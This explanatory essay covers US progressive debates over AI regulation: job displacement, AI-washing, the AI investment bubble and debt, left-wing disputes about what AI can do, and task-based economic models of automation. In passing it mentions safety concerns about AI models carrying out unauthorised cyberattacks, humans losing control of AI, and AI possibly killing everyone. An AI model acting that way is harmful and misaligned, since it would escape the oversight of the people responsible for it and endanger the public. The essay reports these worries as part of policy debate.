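# Job displacement, the AI investment bubble and progressive AI regulation

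## What the question means and why it arose

Progressive AI regulation is the law that the American left and centre-left want for artificial intelligence (AI), but its supporters disagree about its purpose. AI companies sell software that writes code, drafts documents and answers customers, and some people on the left want the law to focus on the jobs this software may take. Others worry more that the hundreds of billions of dollars a year companies spend on the computers that run it could end in a financial crash. A third group wants the law to focus on catastrophe caused by AI systems themselves. The question is whether lost jobs or a possible crash should decide what progressives ask of AI law.

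"Progressive" covers left-wing politicians, unions, and the think tanks and magazines close to them. In Congress, the word refers more narrowly to members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a bloc of House Democrats. *Progressives lay out plan to test Trump on his economic promises* (Mollman, 2026) reported that the caucus expects more than 105 members in the next Congress. Democrats outside the bloc do not all share its views on AI. *AI & Tech Brief* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported that Representative Frank Pallone had called in June for a freeze on building data centres, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers that run AI. Josh Gottheimer, a moderate, wanted to keep building them to stay ahead of China.

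### The terms

Displacement is the loss of work because AI does tasks that employers used to pay people to do. It includes hiring that never happens. If an insurer hands routine claims to an AI system and doesn't replace clerks who retire, it has displaced workers without dismissing anyone. Such losses are hard to count, so researchers often start with AI exposure, an easier measure that scores an occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do, or how many people already use AI to do. A technical writer would score high and a roofer low, but these scores don't measure job losses.

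Relative decline is a fall in one group's employment compared with that of a similar group. If jobs for programmers under 25 grew by 1% in a year while jobs for older programmers grew by 5%, the younger programmers would be in relative decline even though more of them were working.

A null result is a finding of no statistically clear effect. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one that Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, published in July 2026. McCrory looked at workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Their unemployment had not worsened relative to that of less exposed workers. A null result may still be too imprecise to rule out a large effect, and an average can hide worse outcomes for some workers in the group. McCrory also noted that hiring of young workers in highly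 exposed roles had weakened over the past year.

AI-washing means blaming AI for layoffs that a company would have made anyway. In May 2026, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, thought a little AI-washing was probably happening.

An investment bubble exists when asset prices and spending depend on profits that will be smaller or arrive later than investors expect, though people often use "bubble" as a loose insult. A developer who borrows to build a data centre, expecting customers to fill it by 2028, is in trouble if they don't come until 2035, even if the AI works perfectly. Most of the money at issue is capital expenditure, which is company spending on long-lived assets, in this case mostly chips and data centres. Some of it comes from private credit, which is lending by investment funds, outside banks and public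 bond markets, with little public disclosure. In circular financing, suppliers fund the customers who then buy from them. If a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the same money supports both companies' figures.

Under the safety framing, AI should be regulated because capable systems may be misused, escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Democrats now use this framing more than they did. In July a senior Democratic aide told Guggenheim that the three big items on the agenda of the party's House commission on AI were "jobs, energy and child safety". By December the starting point in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) was unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models and the fear of losing control of them.

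A data centre moratorium is a legal halt to building new data centres until developers or lawmakers meet stated conditions. People may support one for any of the reasons above, or because of their electricity bills.

### How the question arose

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. It described the model as able to hold a conversation, answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes (OpenAI, 2022).

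The claim that such software would soon take entry-level office work reached a wide audience in May 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That same month Aneesh Raman, an executive at LinkedIn, wrote that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder". There was little evidence for the claim at the time. Axios listed 6,000 layoffs at Microsoft without showing that AI had taken over any of the work, and reported Anthropic's own finding that people were using AI mainly to help with their jobs. In June 2026 US unemployment stood at 4.2%, though most of the five years in Amodei's forecast still remained.

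Doubters of the larger forecasts have nonetheless come to expect more disruption than they once did. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. One signatory was Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology known for scepticism about AI's effect on productivity. He told Guggenheim that Amodei's figures were still unrealistic, but that AI could "definitely" do 10% of jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. By September Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Progressive Caucus, was calling for public resistance to AI job loss, according to Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026).

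The worry about a crash grew with the spending. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to put more than $720 billion into capital expenditure in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, which Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated was 84% more than a year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, and put the year's total at up to $828 billion. All five companies except Microsoft spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in as cash. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of the spending and partly because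 of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

One day earlier, Casar and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, had introduced a resolution against any bailout of failed AI companies. The sponsors said in the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) that AI-related firms had trillions of dollars of debt, much of it from private credit, and that share prices were almost as high relative to earnings as at the peak of the 1990s technology bubble. The camps overlap despite their different arguments. The resolution's endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, a union, and the Future of Life Institute, which is known for warning about catastrophic AI risk.

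Local opposition to data centres had more ordinary causes. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, reported that residents complained about electricity bills, water use and noise. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The safety framing had become more prominent in September, when Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called the reaction mass panic, which is one position in a continuing dispute among left-wing writers.

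Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and will take control in January 2027, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The House will have 260 Democrats and 175 Republicans, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *As Democrats take Congress, Greg Casar pitches his caucus' progressive agenda* (2026). Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026) reports that the party won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats.

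NPR found that the high cost of living and perceived corruption defined the campaign, so the result should not be read as a mandate on AI. Newsweek's analysts found that the lawmakers keenest on data centres were the most likely to lose their seats. But party may explain much of that pattern, because the outgoing Republican Congress had promoted AI development and Republicans lost almost everywhere.

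President Donald Trump, a Republican, has promised to veto Democratic legislation, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats are 30 short in the House and up to 13 short in the Senate. They do control the committees, which can call AI executives to testify. Democrats could also attach AI rules to the bills that Congress must pass each year, as the policy analyst Ed Mills pointed out in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Mills thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

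### Three questions that people run together

The claim that AI law should address lost jobs or a crash raises three questions that need separate answers: whether the harm is happening, whether it would be serious, and whether AI regulation, as opposed to labour, tax or financial policy, can do anything about it.

The question of how serious job displacement would be has several parts. Bivens and Zipperer distinguish between a lasting rise in unemployment, short-run churn in which some occupations shrink while others grow, and displaced workers finding new jobs only at much lower pay. A country could have plenty of displacement and still have full employment, yet many people could be a good deal poorer.

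The two economists hold that technology mostly determines how fast an economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who gets the proceeds. On that view, the best "AI policy" is stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment, none of which requires a law about AI. By contrast, Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford University economist who also signed the July statement, told Guggenheim that companies choose how to design AI systems and should design them to assist workers instead of replacing them. If that choice is real, and if a government could influence it without doing more harm than good, then regulating the technology would serve a purpose that labour law cannot fully serve. Evidence that jobs are disappearing would not resolve this disagreement, which is about where the harm comes from.

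Whether the AI investment boom is a bubble depends on future profits that nobody can yet observe. The damage from a crash would depend on who has lent the money and how much of the economy relies on AI spending. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute attributed about half of US growth in 2025 to data centre construction and to consumption by people whose shares had risen, but they judged that the stock market bubble and the internet build-out of the late 1990s were both much bigger.

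A law requiring independent tests of AI models would not show a pension fund the debts behind a data centre, though a disclosure rule for lenders might. Strict AI regulation could even bring a crash forward. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they had doubts about returns. This objection to strict regulation is weak if waiting would only make the crash larger, but anyone who wants AI law to protect the economy has to answer it.

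Advocates of the safety framing face these questions too, but they can match a remedy to the harm more easily because the danger they describe comes from the AI systems themselves.

### Who holds which powers

No single American regulator could act on all of this. The powers lie roughly as follows.

| Field | Main authorities | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Department of Labor; National Labor Relations Board; states | The department enforces minimum wage and overtime law. The board runs union elections and rules on unfair labour practices. States run unemployment insurance within federal rules. |
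| Finance | Securities and Exchange Commission; Federal Reserve and other bank supervisors | The commission enforces disclosure by companies that sell shares to the public. Bank supervisors oversee banks' lending, including their loans to private credit funds. |
| Technology | Federal Trade Commission; Justice Department; states | The trade commission acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and shares competition law with the Justice Department. States pass and enforce AI laws of their own. |
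| Local planning and electricity | Cities and counties; state utility commissions; Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Local governments control zoning and building permits. State commissions generally set what utilities may charge customers. The federal commission regulates transmission between states. |

Regulators' powers have important gaps. Neither labour agency has a general power to stop employers from replacing staff with software. Union contracts can restrict this, which is one reason progressives care about the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, a bill to make unionising easier. The incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised to bring it up within 100 days. Bank supervisors see private credit mainly through banks' dealings with it, and the bailout resolution's sponsors complain that regulators have avoided closely scrutinising AI companies' debts.

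Technology has the widest gap. Paul Lekas, who represents the software industry in Washington, told Guggenheim in July that the country had no established organisation or process for evaluating AI models before release. An executive order in June had created only a voluntary framework. Representative Lori Trahan plans to introduce a bill requiring independent evaluation, and Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for a separate AI agency.

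States and localities can act without waiting for the federal government, and they made most of the AI rules now in force. Jassem (2026) calculated in *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* that Democrats took governorships in November in states with 37% of the country's planned data centre capacity. They also won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time in 30 years, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A county can refuse a building permit, but that gives it no control over the AI models that run in the next county or over who loses work because of them. Congress can also pass a law that overrides state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. The AI industry has long sought such a law.

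## The arguments on the left over jobs, the bubble and AI's abilities

Left-wing critics of the AI companies mostly agree that the AI boom will hurt workers. They disagree about how, in large part because they disagree about whether the software can do people's jobs. Those who think it can't tend to expect investors to find this out eventually and worry about the crash that follows, while those who think it can worry about how employers will use it. Some writers reject this choice, either because they expect harm in both cases or because they think managers can hurt workers with software that does the work badly.

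### The crash as the threat to jobs

Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, has made a detailed case for worrying about a crash. His argument in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* runs roughly like this:

1. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predict text one small piece at a time, without regard to whether it is true. Errors are therefore a permanent feature. Linking models into "agents" that carry out whole tasks often repeats the errors and enlarges them.
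2. Automation costs jobs by raising productivity, because a company whose workers each do more needs fewer workers. Software this unreliable doesn't raise productivity, and neither national statistics nor most companies' returns show a gain.
3. Many of the layoffs that companies blame on AI, and perhaps most, are therefore AI-washing.
4. Belief in an imminent AI revolution has nonetheless drawn investors into an enormous bet, which companies increasingly finance with debt.
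5. Many of the loans fall due within a few years. If the revenue hasn't arrived by then, the losses will spread through the stock market, private credit and retirement accounts to the rest of the economy.

Scherer concludes that the real risk to millions of jobs is the AI bubble bursting. On this view, politicians who warn of mass automation are repeating the story that inflates the bubble.

The link between the story and the bubble comes from *Bubbles and Crashes*, a 2019 book by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch. Scherer's longer report, Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, draws on the book's idea that investors overlook a technology's shortcomings when they are told it will inevitably bring a revolution. On a call in May, recorded in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Scherer listed the book's three other signs of a bubble: companies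 that deal only in the new technology, uncertainty about how it will make money, and many novice investors. One of his examples was Allbirds, a shoe company that moved into AI computing as "NewBird AI" and whose shares rose by 600%. He grants that the signs are not infallible. They are good evidence of speculation, but they can't be used to predict when prices will fall or how far.

In a December 2025 speech, Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, the novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow explains why the companies would tell such a story. He says investors pay about $10 for each dollar that the retailer Target earns and about $36 for each dollar that Amazon earns, because they expect Amazon to grow. Amazon can then use its expensive shares to buy rivals and pay staff. But a company that already holds 90% of its market has little room left to grow, so it must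 find a new reason for investors to expect growth. In Doctorow's account, AI is the latest such reason, after cryptocurrency and the metaverse.

AI companies promise to replace workers. Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace With AI* (2026), a review of his book, reproduces the calculation he thinks one bank used to value AI at $16 trillion. It multiplies the 32,000 radiologists in the United States by an average salary of $360,000 and assumes that employers would pay 80% of that for software to do the same work. The result is $9.2 billion a year, and the bank repeats the calculation for every other industry. Doctorow finds this absurd because he thinks AI can help radiologists but can't replace them. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), an interview with the socialist magazine Jacobin, he calls worrying about whether AI can do your job a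 blind alley and says the real danger is the bubble.

The calculation has another weakness, which does not depend on what AI can do. Several companies sell similar models. If they all offered a competent machine radiologist, they would undercut each other until the price approached the cost of running it, which could be far below 80% of a salary. Hospitals would then keep most of the savings, and the investors could still lose their money.

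### Displacement as the threat

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, takes nearly the opposite view of the technology. In autumn 2025 he released a report in which his staff estimated that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in ten years. They obtained that figure largely by asking ChatGPT to analyse job descriptions, as Scherer complains. Sanders also supports a data centre moratorium.

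Jacobin took displacement seriously before it interviewed Doctorow. Its July 2025 article *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* grants that AI companies have a motive to exaggerate, since they sell their products as a way to save on labour. But it says that dismissing predictions of displacement as hype is a normal response to fear of the unknown, and it calls for egalitarian policies "right now".

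The case for acting early needs weaker premises than Scherer's criticism suggests. It requires that large displacement is likely enough to plan for, that the owners of AI could keep most of the gains under present law, and that governments need years to set up new social insurance, as they usually do. If all three hold, waiting for proof means that help arrives after the losses. The figure of 97 million could be wildly wrong without weakening this argument much. But the same reasoning would justify preparing for almost any feared change, so its supporters eventually have to show how likely and how large the displacement is.

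The left also has to decide what to ask for. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the New York Times, described two options in early 2026 in *The left need sharper AI politics*. The left could try to preserve human jobs even where machines are cheaper, for the sake of dignity or bargaining power, or it could let the jobs go and tax the new wealth to pay everyone an income. A public-sector union would probably want the jobs and a socialist who dislikes wage labour might want the income, so they would write quite different laws.

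### Harm with or without a crash

Sarah Myers West co-leads the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. In her June 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, she said the damage could come "whether or not the 'AI bubble' bursts".

If AI revenue falls short, the losses will reach people who never chose to invest in AI. The state pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania, for example, have put money into a fund that lends for a Meta data centre in Louisiana. If the revenue does arrive, workers still lose, Myers West argues, because the industry's own vision of success depends on displacing many jobs and devaluing others. Some of the harm is already happening. People who fear for their jobs are spending less, she told the senators, and companies are making decisions based on what they think AI will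 become.

This argument holds however the dispute over AI's abilities is settled, but its claim that AI companies can succeed only at workers' expense is less secure. Doctorow's speech supports that claim with a good example. A hospital could use AI to give its radiologists an instant second opinion, and they might then read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100, because they would look again at the doubtful ones. Patients would benefit, but the hospital would save nothing, and investors don't put hundreds of billions of dollars into making radiology more expensive. However, AI companies can also sell tools that let the same staff produce more. Whether the staff then shrinks depends on how much more of the product people want to buy. So Myers West is right about what many investors hope for, but the industry could make a lot of money even if those hopes aren't met.

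An argument that covers both outcomes is also little help in deciding which to prepare for first. Making private credit more open would not help a clerk who loses work to profitable AI. Myers West asked Congress to relieve household costs, investigate how AI companies finance themselves and stop what she regards as a bailout already under way. Most of these requests address the financial half of her argument.

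### The dispute over autocomplete

The dispute over what AI can do became public in February 2026, when Dan Kagan-Kans published *The left is missing out on AI* in Transformer. He accused left-wing intellectuals of settling on the view that a language model is a glorified autocomplete, the phone feature that suggests the next word. He found versions of this view in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, and in Doctorow's phrase "spicy autocomplete".

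Kagan-Kans traced the view to Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington who co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Bender argues that a language model learns only from the form of language, that is, from which words appear near which others. Meaning connects words to things in the world, so she concludes that training on form alone can't, "in principle", teach meaning, however good the model becomes.

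In *Beyond the Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots' apparent understanding a parlour trick that depends on how people use language. People interpret words by inferring what the speaker must have meant, and they do the same with a chatbot's output. Bender and Hanna also wrote *The AI Con* (2025), which Bender summed up for the podcast All Tomorrows by saying that the claims about the technology are fake and the harms are real.

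Kagan-Kans replied that a system that predicts words well across millions of different cases has probably had to build some internal representation of the world. He added that developers no longer train models only to predict text. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and train it to work through problems in steps. He argued that Bender's "in principle" makes her claim a matter of definition, since no improvement in what models do could count against it. He compared the autocomplete view with an old argument against climate science, that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere and is therefore too scarce to matter. That argument overlooks how the molecule absorbs infrared radiation.

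Kagan-Kans is right about jobs. Bender may well be correct that language models don't grasp meaning, but employers pay for finished work. Kagan-Kans quotes The Nation's claim that AI knows things only in the way a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5. Calculating machines don't understand arithmetic, but they still ended the occupation of "computer", a person who did sums for a living.

His evidence about the left as a whole is weaker. It consists mostly of magazine articles, social media posts and a few well-known authors. He himself treats Sanders as an exception and finds left-of-centre politicians better informed than the intellectuals. The technology journalist Brian Merchant attacked this weakness in a reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Merchant pointed to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, and to local coalitions that have blocked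 data centres. He also cited the popular strikes of 2023, in which actors and screenwriters demanded limits on studios' use of AI, and California's No Robo Bosses Act, a union-backed bill on managers' use of AI. He suspected that critics who call the left ignorant want to change the terms of the debate.

Merchant's examples refute the charge that the left has abandoned the subject. They don't show that the left understands the technology, which was Kagan-Kans's main complaint, and a movement with public support can still prepare for the wrong future. Merchant also concedes that the left can't claim all the credit for that support, because AI executives have frightened the public too.

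Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations on AI policy in California, took a position between the two. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly sides with Kagan-Kans, though she says the left is doing better than he thinks. She writes that whether AI is about to match human intelligence "doesn't really matter" politically, because it is already changing society. She argues that the left needs a programme and a story about how people could live, and that it can't build either around a technology it has called unimportant. She also thinks progressives talk too much about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while conservatives talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work.

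This seems sensible as advice for a campaign, but lawmakers can't set aside the question of AI's abilities so easily. A rule that a human must review every dismissal makes sense whether AI is good or bad at the job, whereas the right design for unemployment insurance depends on what AI can do. A system designed for people who need six months to find similar work will be the wrong one if whole occupations disappear.

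In *The left-wing case for AI*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke goes further than Bracy and gives left-wing reasons to welcome AI. Most concern people whom institutions serve badly. People with chronic pain or poor eyesight, he writes, use language models to operate their computers. Patients whom doctors dismiss can research an unusual illness and argue their case in medical language. Someone without a professional education can write to a landlord or an agency in the dry, legally informed tone that bureaucracies take seriously, and can find out which regulator to copy in.

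Goedecke also expects AI to give poorer students a private tutor. He answers the objection that AI makes mistakes by saying that teachers do too, and cites a 2016 study that found a mathematical error in about 42% of lessons. The comparison is weak, since a lesson contains many statements and he has no matching figure for an AI tutor. But he guesses that cheating will make the typical student's education worse.

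Goedecke deliberately doesn't answer the usual objections to AI, including the one about jobs. He argues instead that laws making AI scarcer or more expensive would take benefits away from disabled and poorer people, whom the left wants to protect. Doctorow might not object to this. He has used AI to transcribe dozens of hours of podcasts, and he expects small, free models of that kind to outlast the bubble.

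### Can employers fire people for AI that can't do the job?

Critics of the autocomplete view also accuse left-wing writers of inconsistency for maintaining both that AI doesn't work and that it will ruin workers. Kagan-Kans called the picture "practically Cubist". Douthat mocked warnings that plutocrats would use "essentially useless" technologies to oppress the world. Goedecke, in *Anti-AI nostalgia and the cult of the past*, borrowed a phrase from Umberto Eco's account of fascism, in which the enemy is "at the same time too strong and too weak".

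Doctorow argues that AI can't do your job, but that an AI salesman can convince your boss to replace you with it anyway. These claims are consistent because the first is about software and the second is about what a manager believes. Managers often act on false beliefs, and Hanna told KQED that AI hype works on their fear of falling behind competitors. She and Bender did not predict mass replacement. Hanna told GeekWire that there were not many cases of AI taking over work entirely, and that it would more likely make jobs worse.

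The harder problem is how long such firings could last. An employer who replaces good workers with bad software should lose customers, notice, and hire people again. Scherer reports that some companies did so quietly, or gave the work to gig workers. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, raised the problem with Merchant in *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy*, a podcast (Bateman and Merchant, 2026). He suggested that if AI is only an excuse for layoffs and the technology then flops, the trend should end on its own fairly quickly.

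There are at least two ways in which it might not. One is that the employer saves money while other people suffer the consequences of the errors. In Doctorow's example, a hospital dismisses nine in ten of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year and pays half of that to an AI company. The remaining radiologists approve the machine's diagnoses very quickly. People are bad at staying alert for rare mistakes, so the radiologists will miss some tumours. They will take the blame because they signed the diagnoses. The hospital sees the savings in its next budget, but the harm emerges over years, in patients who may never learn what went wrong.

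The other is that customers accept worse work if it is cheap. Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, says this happened to the stocking makers. A craftsman knitted a stocking in one piece. The "wide frame" let less skilled workers produce pieces of cloth quickly and stitch them together. These stockings came apart at the seam, but employers still used the frame to undercut the craftsmen. Merchant has collected accounts from hundreds of workers, though he warns that the workers are partly self-selected. Illustrators told him that their largest losses were in pictures for companies' internal use, where something 60 or 70% as good will do. Some translators now correct machine output, which gives managers a reason to pay them less.

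Merchant's version is the most convincing, but it means dropping the claim that AI can't do the job. If buyers accept the result, AI can do the job in the only sense that matters to an employer. Writers who compare AI to the stocking frame should therefore expect displacement to last and stop saying that AI doesn't work.

The claim that AI is plainly useless to customers as well as employers is inconsistent with the claim that it will permanently replace a large share of workers in competitive markets. Doctorow comes close to making both. Washington Monthly reports that he expects no mass unemployment, yet in the speech he said that bosses are "mass-firing productive workers" and that nobody will be able to rehire most of them when the AI is gone. The two statements are consistent only if the firings stay small relative to the whole economy. They may, since the 500,000 technology workers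 he counts as fired over three years are well under 1% of the American labour force.

Doctorow's account also challenges an argument by Scherer, who is otherwise his ally. Scherer infers from the lack of measured productivity gains that AI isn't eliminating many jobs. But if managers can replace people with software that does the work badly, AI can eliminate jobs while productivity stays flat or falls. Scherer answers that many of these companies would have made the cuts anyway, while Doctorow thinks the sales pitch causes them. They disagree about what employers would have done without AI, and a general argument about language models can't settle that.

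### What is left of the case about the bubble

Scherer's premise that language models are too unreliable to replace workers is out of date as of late 2026. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Goedecke notes that models solve mathematics and programming problems far above the median person's level. Scherer also relies on a 2025 finding that AI slowed programmers by 19%, but that finding applies to the tools of that time.

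Scherer went wrong by judging how reliable the finished work must be only from how a model produces text. Reliability also depends on checking. An agent that writes a program can run it, see that it fails and try again, so errors don't have to pile up as Scherer describes. Doctorow, who is no friendlier to AI than he is, says experienced programmers like to use it for tasks whose results they can easily verify.

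Errors are still a problem where work is hard to check. Doctorow describes models that call on a non-existent library of ready-made code because its name sounds plausible. Criminals publish malicious code under that name, and a program that includes it may appear to work while stealing data. This is a good reason to keep skilled people in some jobs, but it can't support the general claim that fears of large job losses are as speculative as fears of extinction.

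The argument about debt is much stronger. On the May call recorded by The Capitol Forum, Scherer distinguished between whether AI revenue will ever be sufficient and whether it will arrive in time to repay the loans, many of which fall due in 2029 and 2030. His doubts about language models bear mainly on the first question. His argument about timing is historical and assumes the technology works. Railways transformed American transport, but in the 1870s investors had paid for more track than anyone could yet use, and the crash led to a long depression. Owners of AI chips have less time to wait for demand than owners of track did. Scherer puts the productive life of a generation of chips at two or three years, perhaps five or six, while the fibre-optic cable left over from the 1990s boom stayed useful for decades.

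For this part of the argument to hold, revenue must fall short when the loans are due, lenders must refuse to extend them, and the losses must be large enough to hurt the wider economy. This could happen even if AI works well, because businesses can take years to reorganise around a new technology and competition can pass most of its value to customers. The opening of *The AI bubble could burst*, a Boston Globe article Scherer co-wrote, makes its case stronger by relying only on debt and meagre revenue.

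Better AI makes a crash less likely than Scherer supposes, because customers will pay more for software that works. Kagan-Kans mentions that AI companies' revenues had been growing five- to tenfold a year, which Doctorow leaves out. Growth at that rate might be enough to meet the deadline if it continued. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and an executive said the expense was becoming hard to justify. Scherer and Myers West both cite this as a sign of poor returns. But Uber's overspending was income for the companies that sold it AI, and is bad news for them only if Uber and others cut back.

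So a crash remains a serious threat to jobs, but Scherer can no longer present it as the real threat instead of automation. Workers could even face both at once. Kagan-Kans doubts that a crash would stop AI development, and Doctorow expects one to leave behind cheap chips and free models, which even employers short of money could use.

Scherer also has a tactical reason for telling politicians to reject the claims made for AI, which is that accepting them lets the industry set the terms of debate. This advice is now risky, because voters who use capable AI at work will not trust a senator who calls it worthless, and may then ignore the senator's warning about the loans. The railway example offers a better argument, because it lets a politician say that the technology works but investors have still borrowed too much to build it.

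## How automation and a crash can each cost jobs, in theory

Scherer and Doctorow disagree about whether AI can eliminate jobs without raising productivity. The economic model that researchers most often use to study automation helps answer that question and also explains how workers can lose income without losing their jobs.

### Tasks, pay and labour's share

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who signed the July statement, built the model with Pascual Restrepo. In it, production is a set of tasks. In an insurer's claims department, these include reading letters, checking policies, phoning customers and deciding what to pay. The employer gives each task to people or to capital, meaning machines and software, whichever is cheaper. Automation adds to the tasks that capital can do.

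When a task moves from people to capital, workers lose that work. This displacement effect lowers labour's share of income, the part of the economy's earnings paid to workers rather than to owners as profit, interest or rent. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Automation lowers costs, so the firm can cut its price, sell more and hire more people for the tasks that remain.

The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. If a clerk handles an insurance claim for $50 and software does it for $10, the insurer saves $40 that it can pass on to customers. If the software costs $48, the clerk still loses the task, but a saving of $2 will attract hardly any new business. Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than excellent automation. This supports Doctorow against Scherer, because jobs can disappear with almost no gain in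 productivity. However, employers in the model judge costs correctly, whereas the bosses Doctorow describes believe what a salesman tells them.

New tasks can make up for the lost ones. The insurer, for example, may need people to audit the software's decisions. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, show that new tasks in which people have an advantage always raise both the demand for labour and labour's share. But nothing guarantees that enough of them will appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. A research review by the Washington think tank Brookings notes that new occupations added jobs in earlier waves of technology, particularly where the technology helped workers instead of replacing them.

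Automation can lower pay without lowering employment. Suppose an economy earns $100 and pays $60 of it to workers. Automation raises the total to $110 but cuts labour's share from 60% to 50%. The same number of workers now share $55, about 8% less. If their share fell only to 57%, they would receive $62.70, or 4.5% more, while the income of capital owners would rise by 18%. In the central case of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages likewise rise while income shifts towards capital. In the same model, wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for workers.

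How far labour's share of income might fall depends heavily on how many new tasks appear. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the simulated share settles at about 60% if new tasks balance automation and about 40% if none appear. The inputs are illustrative, so the gap between the two figures matters more than either figure.

Some of these models rule out unemployment by assumption. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for instance, assumes a fixed workforce and a wage that adjusts until everyone has a job. In that paper, "displacement" means that tasks move to capital while employment stays the same. Such a model is useful for studying pay and taxes, but it isn't evidence that AI won't cause unemployment.

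Employers can also change the tasks in a job without eliminating it, which a count of jobs would not show. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) studied a sample of 9.4 million American job advertisements. From the third quarter of 2023, the average advertised job contained fewer tasks that AI could speed up. About 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and 39% came from employers changing the tasks within similar jobs. The rest came from the two changes combined.

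### How many workers a firm needs

Whether a more productive firm needs fewer people depends on how its customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) uses this elasticity in a simple model of employment in one industry.

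Take a firm of 100 workers whose only cost is wages. AI raises output per worker by 25%, which is within the 15–30% range that del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, report for field experiments. Each unit now needs only 1/1.25, or 80%, as much labour as before. If wages stay the same and the firm passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 20%. Sales grow by a factor of 1.25 to the power of the elasticity. Dividing by 1.25, because each worker produces more, gives the change in employment:

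Employment ratio = 1.25^(elasticity − 1)

| Price elasticity | Sales, if they were 100 before | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 |

So the same software can eliminate 11 jobs or create 25. If the firm kept its old price and took the saving as profit, it would sell no more than before and need only 80 workers.

Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. In Bessen's account, people who could barely afford clothes bought many more when cloth became cheap, and later used cloth for curtains, until most had enough. Output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, partly because incomes also rose, so the mills needed more workers. By the late twentieth century, demand was growing more slowly than output per hour. The main branch of the textile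 industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of the loss.

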